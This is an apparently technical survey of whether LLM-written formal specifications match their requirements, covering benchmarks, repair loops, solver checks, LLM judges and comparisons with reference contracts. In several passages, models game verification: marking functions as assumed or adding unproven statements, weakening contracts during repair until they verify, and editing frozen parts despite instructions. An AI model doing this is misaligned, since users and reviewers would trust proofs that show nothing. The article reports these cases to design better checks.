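The scores vary far more with the method of testing than with the difficulty of the tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score for specifications | What a specification must do to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, 2025 models | 161 short functions | 1.9% | have a proof that it equals the reference |
| CLEVER, 2026 agents | the same 161 | 41.6% | the same |
| COINS | 164 short functions | 28.05% | have a proof for every right output |
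| VERINA | 189 short tasks | 52.3% | agree with the reference, by proof or on tests |
| Verus-SpecGym | 581 contest problems | 77.8% | give the right verdict on every test |

CLEVER and COINS use almost the same problems. Verus-SpecGym's contest tasks are generally harder, yet its best score is the highest of the four. It is also the only one that never needs a model to write a proof or an expert to write a reference specification, and its tests include mistakes that people made on the same problems. It therefore gives the most informative estimate of how often a specification is faithful.

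Some of the differences come from the models and their tools. VERINA and the first CLEVER experiment used models from 2025 or earlier. COINS discarded specifications that did not compile, whereas the agents in Verus-SpecGym and the newer CLEVER experiment could compile a specification, read the errors and try again.

Newer models have overtaken all of these, so current failure rates are probably lower. In October 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 500 contest problems in C (*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*). They added each specification to a program as checks, ran the program on up to 40 tests, and looked at whether the checks stopped it when its answer was wrong. But the models saw the program as well as the requirement when they wrote the specification, so the results measure a different skill and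 are not comparable with the scores above.

### Outside a benchmark

Tasks in Verus-SpecGym come with an average of 234 cases each, whose verdicts are already known. These cases exist because Codeforces has problem setters, software that checks inputs and answers, and competitors who gain from finding mistakes. Someone with a new requirement has none of these. According to Lahiri, only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

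In principle, COINS needs only a requirement, a function signature and some examples from the user. Mutating one right output can produce several wrong ones, which reduces the work. But mutation cannot supply the right output for a new input or determine whether an unusual input is valid. For example, if a program processes a list of tickets, somebody has to specify whether the list may be empty.

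The examples must also include cases that would reveal a misunderstanding. Suppose the box office wants every copy of a repeated ticket number removed, and gives the input [7, 8, 9] with the result [7, 8, 9] as an example. A specification that wrongly keeps one copy of each number also passes this test. The input [7, 8, 8, 9] would expose the error, because the correct result is [7, 9] but this specification gives [7, 8, 9]. A user who hasn't noticed the ambiguity has no particular reason to include a repeated number, unless a tool finds such a case and prompts the user about it.

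A model could supply the expected results itself, saving the user the work. But if it has misread the request as asking to keep one copy of each duplicate, it will probably give [7, 8, 9] as the right result for [7, 8, 8, 9], and its faulty specification will pass.

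## What does it show when code verifies against a generated specification?

When a verifier accepts a program, every output the program returns for an allowed input satisfies the postcondition. The generated specification determines which inputs are allowed and which outputs are right, so acceptance is no evidence that the specification is faithful. The documentation for HAMR, a tool that generates contracts for Verus, warns that an incorrect or incomplete contract "verifies just as cleanly as a correct one" (*How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts to Support Formal Verification*).

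In a Java example from *Spec-Harness* (2026), a function must swap the case of a letter and return any other character unchanged. A model's specification covered only lowercase letters, and for those it required only that the result be some capital letter. The verifier OpenJML accepted the specification because the code turns "a" into "A", but a function that turned "a" into "Q" would also satisfy it.

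Code can be right even where its specification has a gap. *DafnyCert* (2026) describes such a case in IronFleet, a distributed system that experts verified in Dafny. The specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did so. A later change could therefore have broken this behaviour without failing verification. Another project, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and each bug allowed an incorrect program to verify.

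### What a proof takes for granted

Verifiers accept some statements without proof. In Verus, a programmer can mark a function so that the verifier assumes its contract and ignores its body, as Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* explains. Programmers need this to call unverified libraries. But a model could mark its own search function this way and have it return 0 every time, and the code that calls the function would still verify.

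In Lean, the placeholder "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains how to find these placeholders by listing the axioms a theorem depends on. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it describes a stricter check, in which someone writes the theorem in a separate, trusted file and a tool confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that theorem. Even this check assumes that the theorem in the trusted file is the intended one.

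Verifiers also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof that Lean displayed as checked because of a fault in all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Other faults lie in software that the proof does not cover. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes 105 million automatically generated test runs against a verified version of the compression library zlib. The verified code had no memory errors, but two other bugs turned up. One was in Lean's runtime, and the other came from a missing specification and let an attacker make the program unavailable.

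*What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs of seL4, a verified operating system kernel. They include working hardware and the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code. seL4's developers consider these assumptions much more likely to cause problems than an error in the proof checker. When a model writes the specification, we must also assume that the specification captures what the user intended, and experiments suggest that it often does not.

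### How an omission survives code generation and repair

One Python task in the benchmark by Qian and colleagues is to return x if a flag is true and y if it is false. A model wrote this specification:

```
postcondition:  if flag is true:   result = x
```

The specification has no line for a false flag. The code generator is given the requirement as well as the specification, so on a task this easy it will probably write the right function anyway. But the verifier would also accept a function that always returns x.

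Repair cannot help, because it starts only when verification fails. In a longer program, verification might fail for another reason, such as a weak loop invariant, and a model would then revise the code using the verifier's messages. But those messages would concern only obligations derived from the specification, which doesn't mention y.

A later step could restore the missing line only by going back to the requirement. In their experiments, Qian and colleagues freeze the specification once the model starts writing code. This stops the model from making the proof easier by deleting a postcondition, but it also means that omissions can't be corrected.

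### VeriCodeBench

VeriCodeBench, a benchmark from September 2026, has 400 problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. For each problem, Qian and colleagues wrote a reference program that verifies and a list of obligations that the specification should contain. The model sees neither and must write both a specification and code that meets it.

An automatic solver measures coverage, the share of listed obligations that the generated specification includes. A postcondition counts if it implies the listed one, and a precondition counts only if it allows every input that the listed one allows. A problem is a joint success if the specification covers all the obligations and the code verifies.

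The coverage score can be too high or too low. It is based on whether each listed obligation appears among the generated clauses, so it can miss an extra precondition that excludes valid inputs. A clause can also lose credit because of how it is written. In one Rust task, the program must shorten a vector by one element and leave the rest unchanged. One specification stated this as a single equation and scored two out of three, although such an equation would normally determine both the length and the contents.

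Qian and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code, Qwen3.6-plus and Claude Sonnet 5. With direct prompting (one specification and one program, without repair), 71.0% of programs verified but only 44.1% were joint successes, because the solver found the specification incomplete for nearly two in five verified programs. *VerusEval* reports a similar problem. Its three further checks left only 42.3% of accepted results unflagged.

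The gap was much wider in some languages than in others:

| Language | Average coverage | Verified | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 51% | 56% | 17% |
| Java | 77% | 82% | 47% |
| Rust | 68% | 72% | 49% |
| Python | 90% | 75% | 63% |

These are averages over the four models. The problems differ between languages, so the table does not show that C itself causes the low scores. But C specifications often must state details that a plain-language request leaves out, such as which memory the function may change.

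When DeepSeek V3.2 could revise its C programs in response to the verifier's messages, the number of verified programs rose from 34 to 60, but the number that also had a complete specification rose only from 8 to 11. Coverage stayed at 32% because the specifications were frozen. The share of verified programs with a complete specification fell from 24% to 18%, so a successful proof was weaker evidence that the program did what the user wanted.

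### Letting repair change the specification

Allowing repair to change the specification can make matters worse. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified C*, tested this with VeriGen-C, a system in which GPT-5.4 writes a C program and its contract together. After a failed proof, the system first revises only the contract and annotations, with instructions to preserve the requirement's content. It may change the code only after at least two such attempts, and only if there is evidence that the code's structure is blocking the proof. In a simpler version, the model could rewrite code and contract together after every failure.

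A separate check then compared each verified contract with the requirement. It was lenient, because a contract could pass even if it covered only one branch of the required behaviour. It mainly rejected contracts that contradicted the requirement or contained only general conditions, such as memory safety.

| Benchmark | Tasks | VeriGen-C: verified | VeriGen-C: also passed the check | Simpler version: verified | Simpler version: also passed the check |
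|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X | 164 | 95 | 73 | 80 | 39 |
| FM-Bench | 70 | 61 | 56 | 58 | 9 |
| LiveCodeBench Lite | 201 | 142 | 118 | 128 | 54 |

On FM-Bench, the two versions verified almost the same number of programs, but in the simpler version, 46 of the 58 verified contracts contained only general conditions. This shows that a repair loop can reach a high verification rate by losing most of the requirement. The experiment does not isolate the effect of rewriting code and contract together, because the simpler version also lacked a step that diagnoses why a proof failed.

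The check rejected 51 of the 298 verified contracts even for VeriGen-C. An expert who labelled all 298 without seeing the check's results agreed with 97% of its decisions.

The choice of model made a similar difference. On HumanEval-X, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview verified 124 programs in VeriGen-C and GPT-5.4 verified 95, but 77 and 73 of those programs remained after the check.

### Fuller specifications are harder to prove

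Repair cannot restore a condition that the specification omits, so Qian and colleagues also tried to prevent omissions. Their system, CodeNova, asks the model to list every separate condition in the requirement, translate each one, and review the result for gaps. CodeNova then freezes the specification and repairs the code using the verifier's messages. In the flag example, this method added the missing line for y.

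| Method | Average coverage | Verified | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 71.6% | 71.0% | 44.1% |
| Direct prompting with repair | 71.6% | 80.3% | 46.8% |
| Fuller specifications | 77.6% | 65.6% | 45.6% |
| Fuller specifications with repair (CodeNova) | 77.6% | 75.7% | 49.1% |

Coverage improved for every model in every language, but fewer programs verified. Direct prompting with repair looks better on verification alone, although CodeNova had more joint successes.

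Kimi's results on Rust were the most extreme. With fuller specifications, coverage rose from 70% to 76%, but verified programs fell from 91 to 60 and joint successes fell from 57 to 43. Repair did not recover any of them. Qian and colleagues think the more demanding specifications made the code and proofs harder to write. They add that some specifications may have been needlessly complex or too restrictive, which coverage does not measure.

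A C example shows how one added condition can block a proof. The function adds the number stored at address b to the number stored at address a:

```
postcondition:          new value at a = old value at a + old value at b
added by the method:    new value at b = old value at b
```

The added condition is sensible because the function has no reason to change b. But nothing in the contract prevents a caller from passing the same address twice. If that address holds 3, the first condition requires the new value to be 6, while the added condition requires it to remain 3. Frama-C, a verifier for C, proved four of the five obligations but not the one for the added condition.

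No change to the function body can solve this. Either the contract needs a precondition that the two addresses differ, or the second condition must be removed. Only someone who knows how other code will use the function can decide which is right. Verification against the shorter contract succeeded without showing that this decision was needed.

In other cases, the problem is in the proof rather than the contract. For a Java function that finds the smallest element of an array, the model wrote a loop invariant stating that some earlier position holds the current minimum. OpenJML could not prove that each pass through the loop preserved this invariant. During repair, the model added a variable that records that position, and the program then verified against the same contract.

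A fuller contract can also make a proof easier. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* found that models verified more C functions when researchers gave them stronger preconditions and postconditions. Those contracts came from programs already known to verify, so they also gave the models reliable information about what to prove.

### Self-written and reference specifications

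To see how much a reliable specification helps, Qian and colleagues replaced the self-written specifications in VeriCodeBench with reference specifications. The share of verified programs rose from 71.0% to 86.9% with direct prompting, and from 75.7% to 92.7% with CodeNova.

Qian and colleagues warn against attributing the missing 16 or 17 percentage points to specification errors, because a reference specification gives the model more information and also changes what it has to prove. For example, in a C task that doubles every number in an array, the reference requires the results to fit into the integer type. With that condition and a better loop annotation, the verifier could finish the proof.

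A reference specification can also make verification harder. Two Rust programs that multiply numbers verified against contracts the model wrote itself but failed against the reference contracts, which required the model to show that the multiplication could not overflow.

Kimi's results on Rust show that verification totals can be equal even when the numbers of joint successes differ greatly. With direct prompting, 91 programs verified against self-written specifications and 91 against the references. Switching to the references made four failing programs verify and four verified programs fail. Only 57 of the 91 programs that verified against self-written specifications were joint successes, compared with all 91 that verified against the references, because a reference specification has full coverage by definition.

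### When the code may be wrong

In VeriCodeBench, the model writes the specification before the code. A developer may instead already have code and want a specification to check it against. Wang and colleagues tested this case with 1,403 human-written C programs for their 500 contest problems. Of these programs, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers on some inputs. The models received the requirement and the program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification. Frama-C then checked the program against that specification.

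If the program is faulty, a faithful specification will make verification fail, but verification can also fail because the specification is wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore used four labels for the specifications of faulty programs, plus "other" for those they could not classify. The table shows how many of the 903 programs fell under each label.

| Label | Verification | Meaning | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
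|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | fails | matches the requirement and exposes the bug | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Wrong | fails | does not match the requirement | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Misled | passes | follows the faulty code | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Weak | passes | too permissive to expose the bug | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Other | either | impossible to classify reliably | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| No label | not run | invalid syntax | 413 | 176 | 390 |

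Each of the three models wrote a faithful specification for about a quarter of the faulty programs. GPT-5.5 wrote far more valid specifications than the other two, but the number of faithful ones was hardly higher.

One of the contest problems shows how a specification can copy the code. The task is to count the cells in a diamond shape. The first diamond is a single cell, and each later one adds every cell that shares a side with the previous diamond, which gives 1, 5, 13 and so on. A correct program computes the count as 2n(n-1)+1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it used the same formula as the postcondition, and the program verified immediately. When it was also given the requirement, it specified how each diamond grows from the one before. Frama-C could not prove that the formula matches this description, because the proof needs induction.

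The specification that failed was closer to the requirement and would have been more useful. Suppose the program had contained a typo and computed 2n(n+1)+1, which gives 13 cells for the second diamond. A postcondition copied from the code would contain the same error, and the program would still verify.

Misled specifications outnumbered weak ones for all three models, but this comparison relies on automatic labels, which are doubtful evidence for it. The labels come from running each program with its specification added as checks. If Frama-C has proved that the program meets a postcondition, a run should not violate it, so the checks should stop the program only when an input breaks the precondition. A postcondition that copies the bug would then tend to be labelled weak. Better evidence comes from reviewers who examined 150 of the specifications by hand and labelled 48 as misled and 27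 as weak.

### How much a successful verification is worth

Only 4% to 9% of the faulty programs verified, but this is less reassuring because few of the correct programs did either. The last column below combines the two rates, assuming that a program is equally likely to be correct or faulty before verification.

| Specifications written by | Correct programs verified | Faulty programs verified | Chance that a verified program is correct |
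|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 of 500 | 83 of 903 | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 126 of 500 | 33 of 903 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 of 500 | 69 of 903 | 67% |

When a program verifies against a specification written by GPT-5.4-mini, the chance that it is correct rises only from 50% to 61%. Successful verification against a GPT-5.5 specification is much better evidence of correctness. A failed verification is weak evidence of a bug with any of the models, because three quarters of the correct programs failed to verify even against GPT-5.5's specifications.

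*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) reports better results for Python. Its system proved 72 of 103 correct programs and 5 of 103 deliberately altered ones, so about 94% of its proofs were for correct programs. Some of its wrong verdicts came from preconditions that the documentation did not state explicitly.

Wang and colleagues also tested HoarePrompt, a method in which a model works through a program and describes the program's state in plain language. On 557 of the programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the faulty ones. It was a far better guide to correctness than these formal specifications, although it cannot prove that code is correct.

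### Why repeated repair can drift toward the faulty code

Suppose a model writes a faithful specification for the diamond program with the typing error. Verification correctly fails, because the program gives wrong answers. If the model assumes the specification is at fault and tries again, better annotations will not help. The proof can succeed only if the model copies the wrong formula into the postcondition or weakens the condition on the result.

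Wang and colleagues designed RULER to avoid this. The model first derives the preconditions and postconditions from the requirement alone. It then receives the code and revises the specification using the verifier's messages, while a model acting as a judge decides when to stop. The judge can accept a specification that it rates as faithful even if verification fails.

Across the three models, RULER raised the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs from 676 to 799. Most of this improvement seems to come from fixing syntax, because the number of valid specifications rose from 1,730 to 2,205 while the share of them that were faithful fell from 39% to 36%. With GPT-5.5, the number of faithful specifications peaked after the first round of repair and then declined slightly. The results of VeriGen-C's simpler version on FM-Bench are stronger evidence that repair can damage a specification.

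The study of C programs is a poor guide to current agents for several reasons. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning mode, and with the basic prompt the models could not correct syntax errors. A third of GPT-5.5's specifications were labeled "other", often because they were too complex for the tests. If all of those were faithful, its success rate would be 60% instead of 26%. However, the standard for "correct" was loose, since a specification could meet it while accepting more than half of the wrong answers in the tests.

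### When one model writes the specification, code and proof

If a model interprets a box office's request as keeping one copy of each repeated ticket number, it will write a specification that requires this, write code that does it, and prove that the code meets the specification. The proof rules out many coding mistakes, but it is not independent evidence of what the box office wanted.

A specification written before the code exists cannot copy the code's bugs, but correct programs appear much less likely to verify against it. In Wang and colleagues' tests on correct programs, 36.6% verified against GPT-5.5's specifications when the model was given only the code, 25.2% when it was given the code and the requirement, and 10.4% when it was given the requirement and the function's signature. In the last case, however, the model also had to write loop invariants for loops it could not see. CodeNova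 avoids this problem by freezing the precondition and postcondition early and leaving the loop invariants until the code exists.

A model may change the frozen parts even when instructed not to. In an example from *DafnyPro* (2026), a model that was supposed to add only loop invariants also changed the starting value of a loop variable from a+1 to a. An automated check should therefore compare the files before and after each step. It should also search for statements that the verifier accepts without proof, since adding one is an easy way to make verification pass.

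A frozen specification can still be wrong, and a failed proof may be the first sign of it, as with the two addresses in C. If the agent decides the specification is wrong, it should propose the change separately and justify it from the requirement, so that someone can review it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software for which agents wrote the specifications and a human reviewed them against the published standard. A user's request may give a reviewer less to check against, since it may not specify whether the two addresses can be the same.

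## What do logical checks, reference specifications and LLM judges catch?

Tools can find some faults in a specification's logic before any code or test cases exist. They use an SMT solver, the kind of program that Dafny and Verus rely on for most of their proof work. The solver searches for values that make a set of conditions all true. It returns such values, reports that none exist, or stops without an answer.

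### Contradictory requirements

Amazon added a check of this kind to Kiro in May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Kiro's *Analyze Requirements*, the check runs between the requirements and design stages and takes minutes. A language model first rewrites vague requirements so that each states its conditions and an observable result. The model then translates the requirements into logic, and a solver looks for conflicts and gaps.

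Kiro's *Requirements analysis* illustrates this with five rules for an order system:

```
R1   submitted and in stock        ->  fulfil the order
R2   submitted and not in stock    ->  put it on backorder
R3   always                        ->  never put an order on backorder
R4   cancelled                     ->  refund all payments
R5   cancelled and refunded        ->  do not fulfil the order
```

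Simply asking whether all five rules can hold together reveals nothing, because they all hold when nobody submits or cancels an order. The query has to add the situation in which a rule applies:

```
R1 and R2 and R3 and R4 and R5
and submitted and not in stock            ->  no solution
```

The solver also returns the smallest set of rules that conflict, here R2 and R3. A second conflict is harder to see. If a customer resubmits a cancelled and refunded order and the item is in stock, R1 requires the system to fulfil the order and R5 forbids it. The solver also finds that only R3 applies when nobody has submitted or cancelled anything. This could be a gap in the rules, or doing nothing could be correct, so the tool has to prompt the user to decide.

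A solver uses only the facts in its input. If the input doesn't state that a customer can't cancel an order before submitting it, the solver may report a conflict that could never occur. Kiro's analysis therefore has the LLM generate such background facts several times and keeps those that recur. Kiro still names unstated domain knowledge as the area that most needs work, and describes its evaluation qualitatively, without giving error rates.

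*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) reports results for a similar system, VERIMED, which translated 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logic. The solver found no contradictions and no requirements with impossible conditions, but it found two that were redundant because the others already guaranteed them. One of these is that the machine must stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the vein line falls below a limit. Under another requirement, this pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg above the limit, so the alarm condition never arises. A verifier that assumed this was true would accept a machine without the alarm.

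Hall and Eiers then wrote a faulty version of each requirement and substituted them into the set one at a time. All 64 altered sets were still consistent. One required the machine to do the opposite of disconnecting the patient and sounding an alarm when the dialysis fluid fell below 33°C. They used the simple consistency query, without the added situation, so a query like Kiro's might have caught some of the faults. But no consistency query can catch a wrong threshold that no other rule mentions. Comparing each faulty requirement with the original exposed 63 of the 64 faults, but this check requires already having a correct version.

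### Conditions that nothing or everything satisfies

Small slips can make a contract vacuous. Here are two possible ones in the contract for the search task:

```
precondition:    n >= 1
                 for all i and j:  arr[i] < arr[j]

postcondition:   0 <= pos  or  pos < n
```

The precondition should apply only when i comes before j. As written, it also covers the case where both are 0 and requires arr[0] to be less than itself, so no array satisfies it. The postcondition has "or" in place of "and", and every whole number is either at least 0 or less than n. One query exposes each fault:

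```
Is there an input that satisfies the precondition?              no
Is there a pos with pos < 0 and pos >= n, for some n >= 1?      no
```

These solver queries catch only specifications that accept every output or none. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) includes an assertion that a model wrote for the task of deciding whether two squares intersect. It requires only that the answer be "YES" or "NO". The assertion is not vacuous, because a solver can easily find an output that violates it, such as "MAYBE", but it accepts the wrong answer for every pair of squares.

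The search contract that never accepts -1 would also pass, because its postcondition accepts the positions where k occurs. To expose the fault, the solver would have to find an allowed input for which every output fails, such as [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] with k = 24. That query is harder because the solver must rule out all outputs.

### Checking a specification as it grows

Lee and Heo's system, Expecto, builds a specification from the top down and checks it after each step. In one task, a bomb destroys every wall in its row and column of a grid, and the program must find out whether one bomb can destroy all the walls. The model first states the answer using two conditions, "valid position" and "wipes all walls". It describes these in prose at first and defines them later.

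Suppose it then defines a valid position (x, y) in a grid of n rows and m columns as

```
0 <= x < n   and   0 <= y < m
```

The task includes an example with a single cell, where the correct position is (1, 1). The specification rejects this answer because 1 is not less than 1. The solver can therefore report the error before the model has defined the second condition, "wipes all walls".

Even without examples, Expecto checks that at least one input-output pair satisfies the specification and at least one does not. Lee and Heo measured what each kind of check added. The table shows how many specifications accepted all the correct outputs and rejected more than half of the wrong ones.

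| Checks during writing | HumanEval+ (164 tasks) | APPS (127 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and types | 85 | 35 |
| Also the two logical queries | 93 | 40 |
| Also three examples per task | 103 | 59 |

On the harder APPS tasks, three examples helped far more than the logical queries. The standard was lenient because most of the wrong outputs were correct outputs for other inputs. But the model, GPT-4.1-mini, is small and now old.

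The results were much weaker on 501 methods from real Java projects with known bugs. Only 42 specifications both accepted the behaviour in all the passing tests and exposed the bug. Another 401 accepted the passing behaviour but missed the bug. The best version of the older method, nl2postcond, produced 14 specifications that met both criteria.

One of the errors that the logical queries caught was found by luck. A specification should have used the numbers from 1 upwards but used list positions, which start at 0, so it included the number of divisors of 0. Expecto's definition counts divisors in the range from 1 to 0, which Lee and Heo's notation treats as a contradiction. If the notation had treated it as an empty range, the specification would have been consistent and required the wrong total.

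### Comparing several generated versions

A model can translate the same requirement several times, and a solver can compare the results. For two versions A and B, it needs two queries:

```
Is there a case that A allows and B forbids?
Is there a case that B allows and A forbids?
```

If both answers are no, the versions mean the same thing, even if they look different. Otherwise, the solver returns a case where they differ.

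Hall and Eiers had a model translate each of 64 dialysis requirements five times, and the translations disagreed on 12 of them. Two of the requirements set limits for detecting air in the blood line, one for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and the other for "200 to 400 mL/min". The translations disagreed about which limit applies at exactly 200. The model then reworded all 12 requirements until its translations agreed. That agreement shows that the new wording is clear, but the model's rewording settled the reading, so an engineer still has to confirm which limit applies at 200.

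If nearly all the translations agree, Kiro's analysis uses the most common one. If they split between a few readings, such as erasing a deleted record or only hiding it, it asks the user. If few of them agree, it discards them all, and the requirement needs rewording.

Choosing the most common of several generated specifications is risky because models often make the same mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or -1 if there is no such position. Of 30 specifications from Qwen3.6-Flash, five were correct and eight wrongly accepted -1 for every list, so a vote would choose the faulty version. For [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the right answer is 1, but the faulty version also accepts -1, which is what a program that forgot to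 check position 1 would return.

In that case the disagreement was at least visible. If all the versions share the same mistake, the solver finds them equivalent and the check flags nothing.

Dai and colleagues try to make shared mistakes less likely by having the model write in two different notations. Their method cuts ten sample specifications into fragments and uses the fragments to build two small languages, designed so that the same specification has a different structure in each. The model writes ten specifications in each language, and the method accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

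The table compares this with voting and back-translation, averaged over three model settings. A specification counts as "correct" if it accepted every recorded correct output and rejected at least one wrong output from every buggy program.

| Method | HumanEval+: tasks with an accepted specification | HumanEval+: accepted ones correct | LiveCodeBench: tasks with an accepted specification | LiveCodeBench: accepted ones correct |
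|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of 30 versions | 73% | 33% | 49% | 20% |
| Back-translation | 65% | 37% | 52% | 18% |
| Agreement between two notations | 30% | 51% | 9% | 47% |

On HumanEval+, voting gives a wrong specification for roughly half of all tasks, and agreement between notations does so for about 15%. Agreement also gives fewer correct specifications, for about 15% of tasks compared with 24% for voting. That loss is worthwhile if a person will write or check the specifications for the remaining tasks. However, even with agreement, the strictest method, about half of the specifications given are wrong.

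Using two notations reduced shared mistakes only modestly. On HumanEval+, 25% of pairs of wrong specifications were equivalent when the model used one notation, and 22% were when it used two. On LiveCodeBench, the figure fell from 10% to 6%. Most of the wrong specifications the method accepted were for tasks where none of the ten samples was correct.

Changing the notation can also reveal an ambiguity that is hidden when most specifications agree. One task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, occurs inside another word, and its description does not mention empty words. The largest group of specifications in the ordinary notation required "true" for an empty word, while most of those in one of the new languages required "false".

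### Translating back into plain language

In back-translation, a model turns the formal specification into prose again. Someone can then compare this prose with the original requirement. Take the specification from Qian and colleagues that covered only one value of a flag:

```
requirement:        return x if the flag is true and y if it is false
specification:      if flag is true:  result = x
back-translation:   if the flag is true, the function returns x
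```

The last line makes it easy to notice that half of the requirement is missing. The model that translates back should not have access to the requirement, because it might then fill in the missing half.

Some tools use a solver instead of a reader. A model translates the new prose back into logic, and the solver checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. This automates the check but makes it worse at catching omissions. In the flag example, the new prose no longer mentions y, so the second formal version will probably omit it too, and the solver will find the two versions equivalent.

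The automatic version mainly detects changes in meaning between translations. All 64 dialysis requirements passed it. Of 144 requirements for a pump that delivers painkillers, nine failed at first, some because a translation had dropped the "else" part of a rule or mixed up alarm settings. Using a separate comparison of the texts, *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) found that rules that failed such a check had 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. A failure is therefore a useful warning, but a pass is weak evidence, since only about a third of the specifications that passed in Dai and colleagues' HumanEval+ tests were correct.

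### Asking a language model to judge

A model can also check whether a specification matches its requirement. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on the 527 GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that compiled. They used the same model as the judge and gave it each specification with its requirement and a few test cases.

| | Passed all tests (336) | Failed a test (191) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approved | 310 | 49 |
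| Judge rejected | 26 | 142 |

The judge approved 26% of the specifications that failed the tests and rejected 8% of those that passed. Some of these rejections may have been right, because a specification can pass every test and still be unfaithful. Keeping only the specifications the judge approved raised the share that passed the tests from 64% to 86%. This improvement took very little effort, but about one in seven of the approved specifications was still faulty.

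A judge's score also depends on what it compares the contract with. In *VerusEval*, contracts that had passed verification scored an average of 0.93 out of 1 when a judge compared them with the code, and 0.78 when it compared them with a reference contract. The first score is a poor guide to faithfulness, because a verified contract already fits its code.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, compared LLM judges with other checks on mathematical statements in Lean. They had altered most of the statements by fixed rules, and they set each method to wrongly flag 3% of the faithful ones. Back-translation caught 59% of the altered statements, and an LLM judge caught 63%.

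Mohammad and Sheikh's own method caught 90%. It derives statements that should and should not follow from the original prose, then uses Lean to check which ones follow from the formal version. For example, a function that is continuous on a closed interval is also uniformly continuous there, but one formal version of this theorem left out "closed". The method tested that version with the function 1/x between 0 and 1, excluding the endpoints, and the theorem failed. The same approach might work for program specifications, but they did not test it on them.

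### Comparing with a reference specification

With a trusted reference, a verifier can compare two contracts for all inputs. Let P and Q be the generated precondition and postcondition, and P0 and Q0 those of the reference. If the verifier proves all four of these implications, the contracts are equivalent:

| Implication to prove | Fault in the generated contract if it is false |
|---|---|
| P0 implies P | precondition too restrictive |
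| P implies P0 | precondition too permissive |
| Q implies Q0 | postcondition too permissive |
| Q0 implies Q | postcondition too restrictive |

In the VerusEval task of returning a shortest list from a collection S, the generated contract did not require the result to come from the collection:

```
P0 and P:   S is not empty

Q0:         r is in S  and  r has the minimum length in S
Q:          r has the minimum length in S
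```

The preconditions are the same, so the first two implications hold. Q0 implies Q because Q is one of the two conditions in Q0. But Q does not imply Q0. If S consists of [1, 2] and [3], the result [9] satisfies Q because it has the minimum length of 1, but it is not in S. The one false implication shows that the postcondition Q is too permissive.

### A failed proof is not a proven difference

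The verifier may fail to prove an implication that is true. The implications can also be false in ways that don't matter, because VerusEval compares the postconditions on all inputs, including those that the preconditions exclude. For example:

```
both preconditions:         n >= 1
generated postcondition:    result = n
reference postcondition:    result = absolute value of n
```

The two contracts agree on every allowed input. But for n = -3, which is not allowed, one postcondition requires -3 and the other requires 3, so neither postcondition implies the other. Only a concrete case on an allowed input, like [9], proves that two contracts differ.

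VerusEval applied these comparisons to 13,716 generated files from four systems and five models, all now old. Verus accepted about half of the files. Of the 7,081 accepted files that contained the right function, 42.3% had no flags from any of three checks: the vacuity queries, a set of input-output cases, and the comparison with a reference. At least one check flagged 53.5%, and the rest had incomplete results. More than half of the flagged files were flagged only because a proof failed, so the true share of faulty contracts is probably lower than 53.5%.

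Of the accepted files, 23.6% failed at least one input-output case, and the comparison flagged nearly all of these too. Verus could prove equivalence to the reference for only 63.2% of the files that passed every case.

To find out which real differences the cases miss, the researchers made 943 altered contracts, each with a known difference from its reference:

| Change to the contract | Altered contracts | Exposed by the cases |
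|---|---|---|
| Precondition more restrictive | 394 | 391 |
| Precondition more permissive | 62 | 46 |
| Postcondition more permissive | 415 | 334 |
| Postcondition more restrictive | 72 | 0 |

The zero follows from how the researchers made the cases. They got each correct output by running the reference program, and the existing code still satisfied the altered contracts. For example, a task might allow the shared elements of two lists in any order, while the program happens to sort them. A contract that demands sorted output would accept every recorded answer but reject a correct program that returned [5, 4]. Comparing the contract with the reference specification can expose this error, because the reference specification accepts [5, 4].

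### Faulty references

The comparison can flag a correct contract if the reference is too weak. For 42.5% of the flagged contracts, Verus proved that the generated contract was at least as strong as the reference but could not prove the reverse. In these cases, the generated contract may be too strict or the reference too weak.

The researchers reviewed 61 of the 762 reference contracts, chosen using several warning signs, such as most of the generated contracts guaranteeing more than the reference did. They found likely defects in 36. Twenty left out a guarantee, seven stated a condition wrongly, six were vacuous, and three concerned properties that a Verus contract cannot express. Because the researchers chose contracts that looked suspicious, the defect rate for all 762 is probably much lower. The reviewers also compared the references with the code rather than the requirements, so they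 could have missed errors that appear in both the reference and the code.

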